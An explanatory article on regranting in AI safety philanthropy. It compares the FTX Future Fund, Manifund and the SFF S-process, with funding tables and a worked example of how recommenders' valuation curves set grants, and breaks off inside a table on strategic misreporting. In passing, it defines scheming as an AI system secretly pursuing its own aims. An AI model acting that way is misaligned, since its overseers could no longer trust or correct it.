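# Regranting and distributed recommender systems in AI safety philanthropy

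## What is regranting, and why do AI safety donors use it?

In regranting, a donor gives money to another person, who chooses the final recipients. This person, called a regrantor, is usually not the donor's employee. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, many regrantors are researchers or employees of AI companies who make grants alongside their regular jobs. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, ran an early regranting programme. Manifund, a charity whose website publishes grant proposals, has run one every year since 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019 and for years distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a related method. It asks a group of outsiders what each application is worth and computes grants from their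 answers. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running directory of funders, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a near-equivalent of SFF's method that takes applicants and judges less time.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give to AI safety, a full-time job and no training in machine learning. One applicant asks for a year's salary and computing costs for a project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. To judge the application, she would have to know whether the method works, whether a team at an AI company has already tried it, and whether the applicant is any good. She can't learn this from the proposal, and the people who could tell her are mostly the applicant's colleagues, rivals and friends. If her average grant is $100,000, she has to make this judgment for a hundred grants, plus every application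 she turns down.

### Four ways to hand over the choice

A donor can hire staff or give to a foundation that already has them. She can also pay into a fund whose standing committee chooses the grants, split the money among regrantors, or ask a panel of outsiders for valuations and use a procedure to combine them.

| Arrangement | Who finds projects | Who decides | How opinions combine | Who answers for mistakes |
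|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own or foundation staff | Staff, through open calls and their own searches | A grantmaker, with a superior's or the donor's approval | Discussion inside the organisation | The staff, whose jobs depend on their judgement |
| Standing committee fund | Mostly the applicants, who write in | The committee | Discussion, then a vote or an average score | The committee as a body |
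| Regrantors with personal budgets | Each regrantor, among people and topics they know | The regrantor alone, subject to light checks | They do not | The regrantor by name, who risks a smaller budget next time |
| Recommenders whose valuations a procedure combines | Mostly the applicants, who write in | Nobody alone: amounts follow from recommenders' and donors' valuations | By formula | Recommenders, organisers and donors, each in part |

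Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, relies on staff. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a committee fund until its parent organisation closed it in August 2026. Some funders combine these types. SFF gives about forty outsiders personal budgets for fast grants alongside its main rounds, and Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors" in a similar role. Lightcone Commons normally adds fees of 5%, and Manifund asks regranting donors for 5% towards its running costs. On $10 million, the donor would pay either one about $500,000, enough to employ a small staff of her own for a year or two.

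The programmes use different words for the same roles. A *donor* is the person or organisation whose money funds the grants; SFF and Lightcone Commons use "funder". A *delegate* is anyone outside the donor's staff to whom the donor gives all or part of the choice of grants. A *regrantor* is a delegate with a personal budget who can recommend grants alone, subject to light checks. A *recommender* is a delegate whose valuations the organisers combine with those of others to set grants; Lightcone Commons uses "evaluator". A regrantor who likes an unusual project can fund it the same week, while a recommender can only influence the result, to a degree that depends on the formula for combining valuations.

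Most of these donors expect a few grants to account for most of the good they do. *Our grantmaking process*, a page of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, compares this "hits-based" approach to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures. The *hit rate*, the share of funded projects that turn out to be outstanding successes by a stated measure, is hard to estimate from a small portfolio. If a donor tries two ways of choosing on a hundred grants each, and one produces hits 5% of the time and the other 3%, the better method yields two more hits on average. But the worse one will produce at least as many hits by luck roughly three times in ten. Donors therefore have reason to look at *metascience*, the empirical study of how institutions organise, fund and judge science, where researchers can compare thousands of grants. However, these researchers often count hits by citations or prizes,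 which are at best a rough guide to whether work made AI safer.

### Two meanings of "person-based"

People often call such funding "person-based", a phrase that conflates having one person choose the grant with giving the grant to a person who is free to decide how to use it. One Manifund grant did both. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recounts that in October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could work on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. One person can also choose to fund a fixed piece of work. Three months later another regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, put $190,000 into a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test for methods that try to remove such knowledge from AI models. An institution can also fund people. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September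 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, says that it funds people rather than set projects, although applications go to a foundation with a small staff.

The arguments for letting one person choose grants differ from those for funding people rather than projects. A single chooser can act on a hunch that a panel would vote down, but can also be wrong with nobody there to object. A grant to a person lets a researcher drop a failing idea without asking permission, whether an individual or a committee made the grant. So a finding that scientists do better work on long, flexible grants is not evidence that one regrantor picks better than a committee, and a donor could adopt either practice without the other.

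### How much money there is, and who controls it

The following figures from Manifund's directory cover the largest funder and the ones most relevant here. Many of these figures are the compilers' best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The totals add up the figures for all thirteen funders in the directory's main table, two of which have no figure for 2025.

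| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| All thirteen | about $566m | about $1,850m |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Part of that drop may not be real, because the 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising its AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62%. SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together account for 7% in 2025 and 6% in 2026. Regranting in the strict sense is smaller still. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away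 $2 million in 2025, which was about a third of the money that passed through Manifund and well under 0.5% of the field's total.

Counting by organisation also makes the funding look less concentrated than it is. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also funds $29.0 million of the grants in SFF's 2026 main round, while Tallinn funds $34.1 million, and both men are among the donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons. So the largest donor in AI safety already uses delegates for a small part of his giving. Delegation has so far changed who chooses the grants much more than who funds them.

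New fortunes may change this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The offering was the largest on record and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5 Trillion Company* (2026). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. A separate TechCrunch estimate, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, combines a company fund worth about $80 billion, staff pledges of about $23 billion and about $53 billion that Anthropic would give to match those pledges.

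Only some of this will go to AI safety, and little of it soon. The company fund's first commitment is $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers. KSL reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the pledged shares may then sit in donor-advised funds, accounts from which the giver recommends donations later. OpenAI has not yet listed, and Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, reported on 12 September that it had postponed its listing. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), the chief executive had ruled out 2026, and the finance chief had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027. The delay matters for the most quoted forecast, by Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger, of roughly $40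 billion a year in new American giving to all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that the figure assumes both listings.

In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety by mid-2026, and that the field could receive $5 billion a year under one optimistic projection. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, counted perhaps only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If 60 people divided the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 equally, each would handle about $31 million. At $5 billion a year, each would handle about $83 million.

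People in the field disagree about whether grantmakers are the scarce factor. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that with one fewer hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, answered with a rough count. He estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 make grants full-time, which is 28 people per grantmaker, and many of those 28 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people *could* work in the field if somebody funded them, and that setting up new organisations takes staff time. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, conceded that a shortage of technical grantmakers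 had limited its spending. But he added that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If good projects are scarce, additional grantmakers will mostly compete for the same ones, and delegates are useful only where they find or start projects that a foundation's staff would not have seen.

### The case for delegation and the case against

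Supporters claim that delegates can do this. Manifund argues that every grantmaker is limited by their own contacts and expertise, and that many outsiders know of one or two good opportunities beyond those limits: "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." This argument rests on each person's first few grants, so it should weaken as their budgets grow. The launch post *We're building grantmaking.ai* adds that the big funders suit large grants and familiar grantees, and that small or early projects fall below their threshold. Supporters also say regranting is faster. Manifund can complete a grant in days, while Coefficient Giving allows up to three months for some of its open calls. But the training organisation BlueDot Impact, whose own staff choose its grants, reports an average of five days for small ones, so quick decisions do not require delegates.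 Manifund also holds that handing out more budgets, and raising those of people who choose well, is easier than hiring and managing a larger staff. Most of these arguments come from organisations that were using them to raise money or building a product based on them. Coefficient has less to gain from its statement that it was slow to see the rising value of technical safety work and was glad another fund had been making independent grants there. That fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has about one full-time employee, so it is better evidence for adding a second decision-maker than for adding dozens.

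Critics doubt that part-time judges know enough. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as an SFF recommender, wrote that people take a month or two to look into the applications, then move millions of dollars based on common-sense judgements that a group seems good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that he had unfavourable information about some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have funded them. Another worry is that regrantors will favour people they know, since their local knowledge comes largely from acquaintances. Committees have the same problem. In an older forum exchange, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a fund manager could only say that a more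 formal policy would probably be ready by the next round. Delegates are also less accountable, because they keep their main jobs if they choose badly, and when a formula sets the grants, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a bad one. It can even become unclear who has the power to decide. After SFF's 2026 round, Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs its grant process, acknowledged "backlash from some Evaluators" and said that the company had not put through some of the applications those evaluators had recommended for funding.

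## How does a regrantor's budget work in practice?

A regrantor's budget is usually a right to recommend grants up to a set total, while the donor or a charity that runs the programme holds the money. The donor's or charity's staff check each recommendation and pay the recipient unless they find a problem. The FTX Future Fund and Manifund both used this arrangement but differed sharply in how much of it they made public.

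### A grant at the Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting. On 28 February, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nick Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, announced that the fund had invited 21 people to give away some of its money part-time. Budgets would typically range from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expire after about six months. Anyone could apply for a budget or nominate someone else. The Future Fund (2022) wanted people who knew of good grants that its own staff would probably miss, and it preferred those without easy access to money. It warned that many of the people its staff most admired in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, would not get a budget.

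In April the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000. More than 50 other people had no budget but could submit recommendations through a short form, and the fund gave those recommendations some deference. It assigned people to the two groups partly at random.

In its June update, the Future Fund (2022) described how one of these grants came about. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student. The regrantor thought it promising and wrote to Leach, offering to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and had to decide soon. The regrantor recommended a grant, staff approved it within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity. He received $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

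Regrantors had to come up with their own grant ideas, handle all communication with grantees and answer for the quality of their choices, so nobody at the fund had to find Leach, read his paper or talk to him. Staff mainly checked whether a grant could do harm, whether the regrantor had a conflict of interest, and whether the payment fitted the fund's charitable purposes and tax status. They also considered how a grant might affect the community around it. They were less likely to approve money for organisations that other effective altruism funders already supported, because they wanted the programme to find new opportunities. They usually answered within 72 hours, then arranged the payment. The fund paid regrantors for their work, based partly on how good their grants looked.

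By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants. The table compares these with grants from the fund's open call, which anyone could apply to, and with grants its staff found themselves. All three rows include some investments in companies, and the averages are calculated from rounded totals.

| Source of the grant | Grants | Value | Average | Grants under $50,000 | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
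| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | about $185,000 | 110 | 60, worth $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | about $390,000 | 6 | 15, worth $5m |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | about $2.9m | 3 | 1, worth $5m |

Most regrants were small, but most of the money went into a few large ones. The 110 grants under $50,000 totalled only $2 million, and many of them paid for students to do summer research or for people to change careers. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more totalled $23 million. The biggest was $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Regrantors made about four-fifths of the fund's AI grants but directed only a little over half of its AI money, and a single large grant could account for much of that money.

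### What the fund learned, and how far to trust it

The open call disappointed the staff. It drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and they funded 4% of them. They had hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about catastrophic risks, but most of the interesting applicants already worked on these problems or belonged to effective altruism. Staff could reject most applications quickly and spent much of their time arguing over borderline ones. They guessed that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the same time. A longer call might have reached more outsiders because, as one commenter pointed out, three weeks is very little time for somebody with a full-time job to hear about the call, think of a project and write it up.

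The staff's own grants went roughly as they had expected. These grants moved the most money and were worth the time spent on them, but the staff had assumed from the start that other funders would have supported most of the best projects anyway, and that they couldn't expand this kind of grantmaking very far. The largest of these grants was itself a form of delegation, since it gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to regrant.

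Staff were most excited about regranting. They thought they wouldn't have known about a majority of the projects otherwise, and judged these about as good as what they funded in other ways. They also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. This eases worries about waste, but it also suggests that regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by backing ones that staff would have turned down. But the 80% is a share of dollars, and the 110 small grants made up only about 7% of the dollars, so staff could have had doubts about every small grant and still reported the same figure.

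Each dollar regranted took less than half as much staff time as a dollar given through the open call. As another commenter noticed, that comparison leaves out the regrantors' own hours. It also leaves out the applicants' hours. Counting those would favour regranting, since 1,700 people had to write an application for the open call, while Leach didn't have to write one.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while others had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund had given out less than a third of the $100 million or more it had set aside for the trial. A donor who announces a hundred regrantors may therefore get the judgement of fewer than fifty, the ones with time and ideas.

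All of this was the fund's own assessment less than four months after the launch, when few projects had produced anything. Staff called several of their findings "too early to tell" and planned a systematic review of the grants in October. The partial randomisation could have allowed a better test. A commenter suggested using it to find out which kinds of grantmaker choose better, and assessing both the rejected and the funded proposals after a few years, but the fund did not last long enough to do this.

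### What the collapse did to grantees

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund shut down with it, as EA Forum's *Future Fund* records. The cause was fraud at the exchange, for which a jury later convicted its founder. Grantees who had been promised money but not paid lost income they had planned around, some after turning down other work. The administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made before it failed, to repay its creditors, so a student who had already received a grant and spent it on rent might have to consider giving it back.

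Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from affected grantees and recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to plan a career change. It supported organisations through separate grants, so this sum is only part of the aid to affected grantees and does not measure what they lost.

Regranting did not cause the collapse. The grants that staff chose came from the same fortune and were exposed to the same bankruptcy. A conventional foundation with an excellent full-time staff would have closed the same week if FTX had been its only donor. Whether FTX survived is therefore not evidence of how well regrantors choose grants.

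But the way the programme worked probably affected who suffered. Regrantors funded many individuals, who can't fall back on reserves as an established organisation can. Regrantors' budgets also let them commit money that the donor had not yet handed over. Manifund's procedure is safer in this respect, because donors pay a registered charity before regrantors commit the money. A grantee who expects a second year of funding still depends on the donor staying rich.

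That dependence remains. In October 2026, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. One respondent had got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude model and would have guessed higher. Another thought safety funding might matter less if AI had stalled. If Chen is right about the donors, letting fifty people choose the grants does not spread this risk, because a crash would shrink all fifty budgets together.

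### A grant at Manifund

Manifund started its programme in 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. It gave 14 regrantors budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Manifund says it was inspired by the Future Fund's regrants, SFF's speculation grants and Fast Grants, a scheme for quick research funding. In its launch post, Manifund wrote that the Future Fund's programme had distributed about $100 million. That is closer to the amount the Future Fund had set aside than to the $31 million that regrantors had used by mid-June 2022.

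Donors can fund the programme as a whole, support particular regrantors or nominate new ones. A regrantor then either looks for projects or picks from proposals posted on Manifund's website. The largest grant of the 2025 cycle combined both approaches. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asked Forethought to apply. Forethought studies how society might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. In February 2026 Nanda gave it $200,000 and published his reasons, mainly that he values Forethought's high-level thinking about what the world should do. Four other regrantors added $165,000.

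After a regrantor commits money, Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its charitable mission, but doesn't repeat the regrantor's assessment of the project. If it approves the grant, it credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money. In 2023 Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By the following programme announcement, it could get money from a recommendation to the grantee's bank account in under a week when necessary (Manifund, 2025).

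Forethought's grant was unusually large. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, listed 146 grants worth $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026. The average was about $14,000, compared with $185,000 at the Future Fund. Roughly three-quarters of the Manifund grants were for about $10,000 or less. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave $600 towards presenting a poster at a conference in Tokyo and $502 towards a researcher's journey from China. A foundation could easily spend more than either amount on staff time considering the request.

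Manifund tells regrantors that good grants are often local, small and fast. Such grants come out of the regrantor's own network, go to people whom larger funders haven't noticed, and pay for things that can't wait, such as computing time or travel. Manifund reasons that an organisation that has raised $1 million or more probably has a track record and somebody in charge of fundraising, so a foundation should already know about it. Regrantors are free to ignore this advice, and some do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, a well-known organisation that runs the forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue. He explained that he had meant to use his budget for individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. It is unclear from his explanation whether he had run out of such people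 or found Lightcone more deserving.

Activity was uneven here too. Going by the amounts on the dashboard, Nanda gave about $450,000 in the 2025 cycle and Joel Becker, then at the research organisation METR, gave about $350,000. Together they gave 40% of the money from a pool that Manifund counts as 13 regrantors. Two of the people listed gave $100 each, and three of the ten regrantors Manifund announced in 2025 have no grants in the list. Between 2023 and July 2026, the programme made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, to 201 projects, and 22 people acted as regrantors.

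### Who gets a budget

When staff no longer judge individual projects, they influence funding mostly by choosing the people who do. Manifund looks for regrantors with "taste", meaning a record of spotting good people and projects before others did. It also wants them to have capacity, ideally at least five hours a month to talk to possible grantees and write up decisions. Finally, it wants dealflow, an investors' term for a steady supply of projects, heard about through work or friends. For this reason it thinks a manager may make a better regrantor than a researcher who works alone. In its later list of candidates, Manifund added "hustle", the energy to make things happen, and asked for at least one of taste, dealflow and hustle, preferably more.

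If all 13 regrantors had worked five hours a month throughout the 2025 cycle, they would have had between six and seven hours for each grant, including time spent on people they turned down. That is plenty for a $600 travel grant to somebody they know, but it is enough for a $200,000 grant only if the regrantor has already learned most of what matters in their day job, which is what Manifund is counting on.

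Manifund also tries to choose regrantors from a range of subjects, places and employers, including London, Washington and China as well as the San Francisco area, and competing AI companies as well as charities. It justifies much of this by comparing regrantors to angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. The comparison helps describe the skill but leaves out an important check. Angel investors who choose badly lose their own money and soon have less to invest, while in a regranting programme somebody has to notice the bad choices and reduce the budget.

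Manifund has become more willing to choose professional grantmakers as regrantors. In 2025 it mostly avoided them, reasoning that they could get the same projects funded without its help. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview because he could use a personal budget for grants that were too small for Longview or that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. For 2026 it was keen to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, a Swiss-based foundation. They have more grantmaking experience than most, but including them weakens the claim that regranting brings in judges the big funders lack. Any value they add must come from grants their employers would find too small, too odd or off-topic.

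### The plan for 2026

For 2026, Manifund set a minimum funding goal of $2 million and a target of $5 million. With $2 million, it proposed to repeat the existing programme, starting 10 to 15 regrantors on $100,000 each and giving more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Those starting budgets total $4 million, leaving up to $1 million for increases and other costs.

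The list of candidates that followed had more than 30 names, and Manifund had changed its plan for the lower sum. If it raised $2 million, it would like to give each candidate $50,000, which would spread about the same money over two or three times as many people. The candidates included eight previous regrantors and others from AI companies, investment, policy and the organisations that earlier regrants had helped to start. Two of them, Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, had helped to run the Future Fund. Many had agreed, but Manifund stressed that others had not yet said whether they were interested. Its posts on the plan give targets and candidates but do not include the sum raised or a final list of appointments. SFF's fast-grant budgets are much larger, at roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, according to Manifund's funder directory.

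Smaller budgets bring variety but limit what each regrantor can fund. A regrantor with $50,000 can pay for some travel and a few months of one person's salary, but couldn't have made the grant to Leach and would need several colleagues to join in before a new organisation could hire anyone. However, Manifund's main argument for regranting is about the first grants that a well-connected person makes, and a small budget covers only those. It also limits the damage from appointing the wrong person.

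In a larger change, Manifund wants employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at such companies, and some now have valuable shares. Manifund had tried a similar arrangement with a programme of very small grants run by the researcher Leo Gao. In *Why self fund your regranting*, it offers the arrangement to anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026. Many Anthropic employees' shares are tied up until spring 2027, so some of this money may come too late for the 2026 programme.

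Someone who gives away only their own money is a donor and has delegated nothing. Manifund mostly provides them with administration. Many donor-advised funds will pay only established charities, but a promising project may be one researcher with no legal organisation. Manifund can act as fiscal sponsor, receiving the donation as a registered charity and passing the money on to the project. It gets the grant agreement signed and makes the transfer. It can also handle loans and investments, and it normally returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account. For example, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arranged a $400,000 loan through Manifund to the research group Ink & Switch. Because self-funders delegate nothing, they could raise the totals that Manifund reports without increasing the money that donors entrust to others. If an employee puts up half of a $100,000 pot,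 only the other half is regranting in the sense that the Future Fund tested.

### What publication allows and what it rules out

The Future Fund published pages of grants and regrants but not a list of regrantors, so an outsider could often learn who had received money without learning who had chosen them. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the project, the amount and the regrantor's explanation.

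Several commenters on the Future Fund's update defended its policy of keeping regrantors' names private. They argued that if the names were public, applicants would flood regrantors with requests and tailor proposals to what each one had written online. Regrantors would also wonder whether new acquaintances were being friendly or looking for money, and one commenter knew a former grantmaker who had left partly because of the flattery. The same commenter conceded that private regrantors could more easily favour their friends and avoid accountability, but judged these risks smaller. The open call had balanced these risks by letting strangers apply. After the fund decided in June not to hold another for the next few months, people who knew no regrantors had much less chance of being found.

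Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, and regrantors' names are public, so critics can question them individually. They could not have done this with the Future Fund's regrantors, whose names they would not have known. Soon after Manifund's regranting launched in 2023, an anonymous commenter objected that one regrantor with a $50,000 budget was a founder's partner and had little grantmaking experience. The founder, Chen, replied that they were married, that she was helping to build the site, and that each of them had a budget mainly so that they could test the site as users. He invited readers to judge the two grants she had recommended. Some still thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for a test.

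Public explanations also help other funders. In 2024 Nanda gave $8,000 towards a survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest. A donor choosing regrantors for the following year can read what each candidate funded before and why. The record is an incomplete guide to a regrantor's judgement, though, because it doesn't show which projects they considered and declined. Not every entry on the dashboard includes a reason, either. One regrantor's $30,000 grant for a project on acausal interactions (how agents might coordinate without communicating) has none.

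This rule makes some grants impossible, such as those for projects that involve dangerous technical information or for political campaigns that would fail if opponents heard about them early. Manifund told applicants with sensitive projects to go to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. Publication can also deter people whose work is not sensitive. One commenter on the launch post thought that a request for medical expenses should not be public. Another pointed out that a public grant record is a bigger problem for someone with a rare name than for somebody called John Smith, because it will appear in every search for the rare name. In 2023 Chen estimated perhaps a 30% chance that Manifund would retreat from full openness within a year, but it still advertises that its grants and the reasons for them are public.

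A commenter on the Future Fund's update proposed one arrangement in between, in which a regrantor could post an anonymous description of the projects they wanted, with a form for applicants. Strangers could then reach the regrantor without knowing who it was, so they wouldn't know whom to flatter. But they also couldn't check the regrantor's record or point out a conflict of interest, so the fund's staff would have to do both.

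## How does the S-process turn opinions into grants?

Manifund's regrantors act alone, and their opinions combine only when two of them happen to fund the same project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software to combine its recommenders' opinions, in a method it calls the S-process. The S stands for "simulation", according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed the process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka.

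Before any money is granted, a donor can see which projects would get grants if she relied mostly on one recommender, then shift part of the budget to another and see what changes. The essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with giving through a foundation, where the donor sets a general direction and leaves the details to staff unless she becomes convinced they are making a mistake. In the S-process, recommenders say how they would spend any possible budget and compete to persuade the donor to give them a larger one.

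### From an opinion to a curve

A recommender does not propose a grant of a particular size. For each project they draw a *marginal value function*, a curve that shows how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the project has already received. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the shape of the curve in between. The simplest shape is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the project can use *M* dollars, then once it has received *m* dollars the next one is worth

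*v* × (1 − *m*/*M*).

Suppose a recommender values a project's first dollar at 10 and thinks the project can use $200,000. The next dollar is then worth 7.5 after $50,000 and 5 after $100,000. These values have no unit. The software compares each recommender's values only with one another, so doubling all of them changes nothing, and recommenders who rate everything highly get no extra influence.

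A recommender's money goes to a project until the next dollar would be worth more elsewhere. If the next dollar is worth 4 in the best alternative, this project gets $120,000, the point at which the value of its own next dollar falls to 4. If the applicant persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, and nothing else changes, the grant doubles to $240,000. Raising the value of the first dollar from 10 to 12 would have added only about $13,000. Applicants therefore gain more from a credible plan for spending a lot of money than from seeming slightly better.

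A recommender who notices this can bend the curve so that the value stays high up to $200,000 and then drops steeply. But this requires understanding how the software will use the curve, and recommenders don't always understand that. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an essay by one of the 2026 recommenders, describes a smart and experienced colleague who had drawn every curve to reach zero by $1.7 million, which would mean that no applicant in the round had any use for money beyond that. When the essay's author objected, the colleague extended some of the curves. Another recommender, who thought they might be this colleague, commented that the figure had made more sense in context.

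Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had been a recommender in four SFF rounds, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that a single curve has to reflect many conflicting considerations. He saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

### Taking turns

The donor draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much she values each additional dollar that person directs. Suppose she values the first dollar through recommender A at 10 and through B at 8, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $2 million. A directs the first $400,000 alone, because until then A's next dollar is worth more to her than B's first. If she gives $1 million in total, A directs about $667,000 and B about $333,000; if she gives $2 million, they direct about $1.11 million and $0.89 million. With the same curves, a bigger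 budget spreads influence more evenly.

The simulation allocates money in small increments, such as $1,000. Each increment goes to the recommender whom the donor's curves currently rank highest, then to the project that this recommender's curves rank highest. The software then moves along both curves and repeats this until the budget runs out.

In a small example, a donor trusts A and B equally, so they take turns allocating money in steps of $10,000, four steps each, with A first. A cares about projects X and Y, and values the next step to X at 10 minus the number of steps X already has, and the next step to Y at 6.5 minus the number Y already has. B cares about X and Z, and values the next step to X at 9 minus the number X already has, and the next step to Z at 6.5 minus the number Z already has.

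| Turn | Recommender | Value of next step to X | Value of next step to the alternative | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 6.5 (Y) | X |
| 2 | B | 8 | 6.5 (Z) | X |
| 3 | A | 8 | 6.5 (Y) | X |
| 4 | B | 6 | 6.5 (Z) | Z |
| 5 | A | 7 | 6.5 (Y) | X |
| 6 | B | 5 | 5.5 (Z) | Z |
| 7 | A | 6 | 6.5 (Y) | Y |
| 8 | B | 5 | 4.5 (Z) | X |

X gets $50,000, Y gets $10,000 and Z gets $20,000. Each recommender's result is the total value they place on all the funded steps, whoever paid for them. A values X's five steps at 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 and Y's single step at 6.5, for a total of 46.5. B values X's steps at 35 and Z's two steps at 12, for a total of 47.

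Z gets money although A has no interest in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that every recommender is excited to fund. B could also afford Z partly because A was paying for most of X. A recommender may direct nothing to their favourite project because others have already paid for it, so a list of what each recommender funded is a poor guide to what they liked.

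Between simulations, recommenders read one another's notes, argue and redraw their curves. A change of mind can have surprising effects. Suppose B tells A that Y's founder is about to leave, and A lowers Y's value by one point, to 5.5 minus Y's steps. On turn 7, A now gives X a fifth step. On turn 8, B sees that X is already well funded and gives another step to Z. The $10,000 that Y would have received therefore goes to Z, which A has no opinion about.

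The donor makes the final decisions and can adjust the amounts, refuse a recommendation or make a grant that the process did not endorse. Her total budget and the recommenders' shares of it are also not settled until the end, so even the recommenders have little idea beforehand how much an applicant will get.

### Letting others pay

B could do better by hiding an interest in X. If B reports a value of zero for X, all four of B's steps go to Z, while A, who still prefers X to Y on every turn, funds four steps of X without B's help. B's total rises from 47 to 50 and A's falls from 46.5 to 34. A could try the same thing. The table shows how many steps each project gets in the four possible cases, and the totals based on A's and B's true valuations.

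| Who hides an interest in X | X | Y | Z | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 1 | 2 | 46.5 | 47 |
| B only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 34 | 50 |
| A only | 3 | 4 | 1 | 47 | 30.5 |
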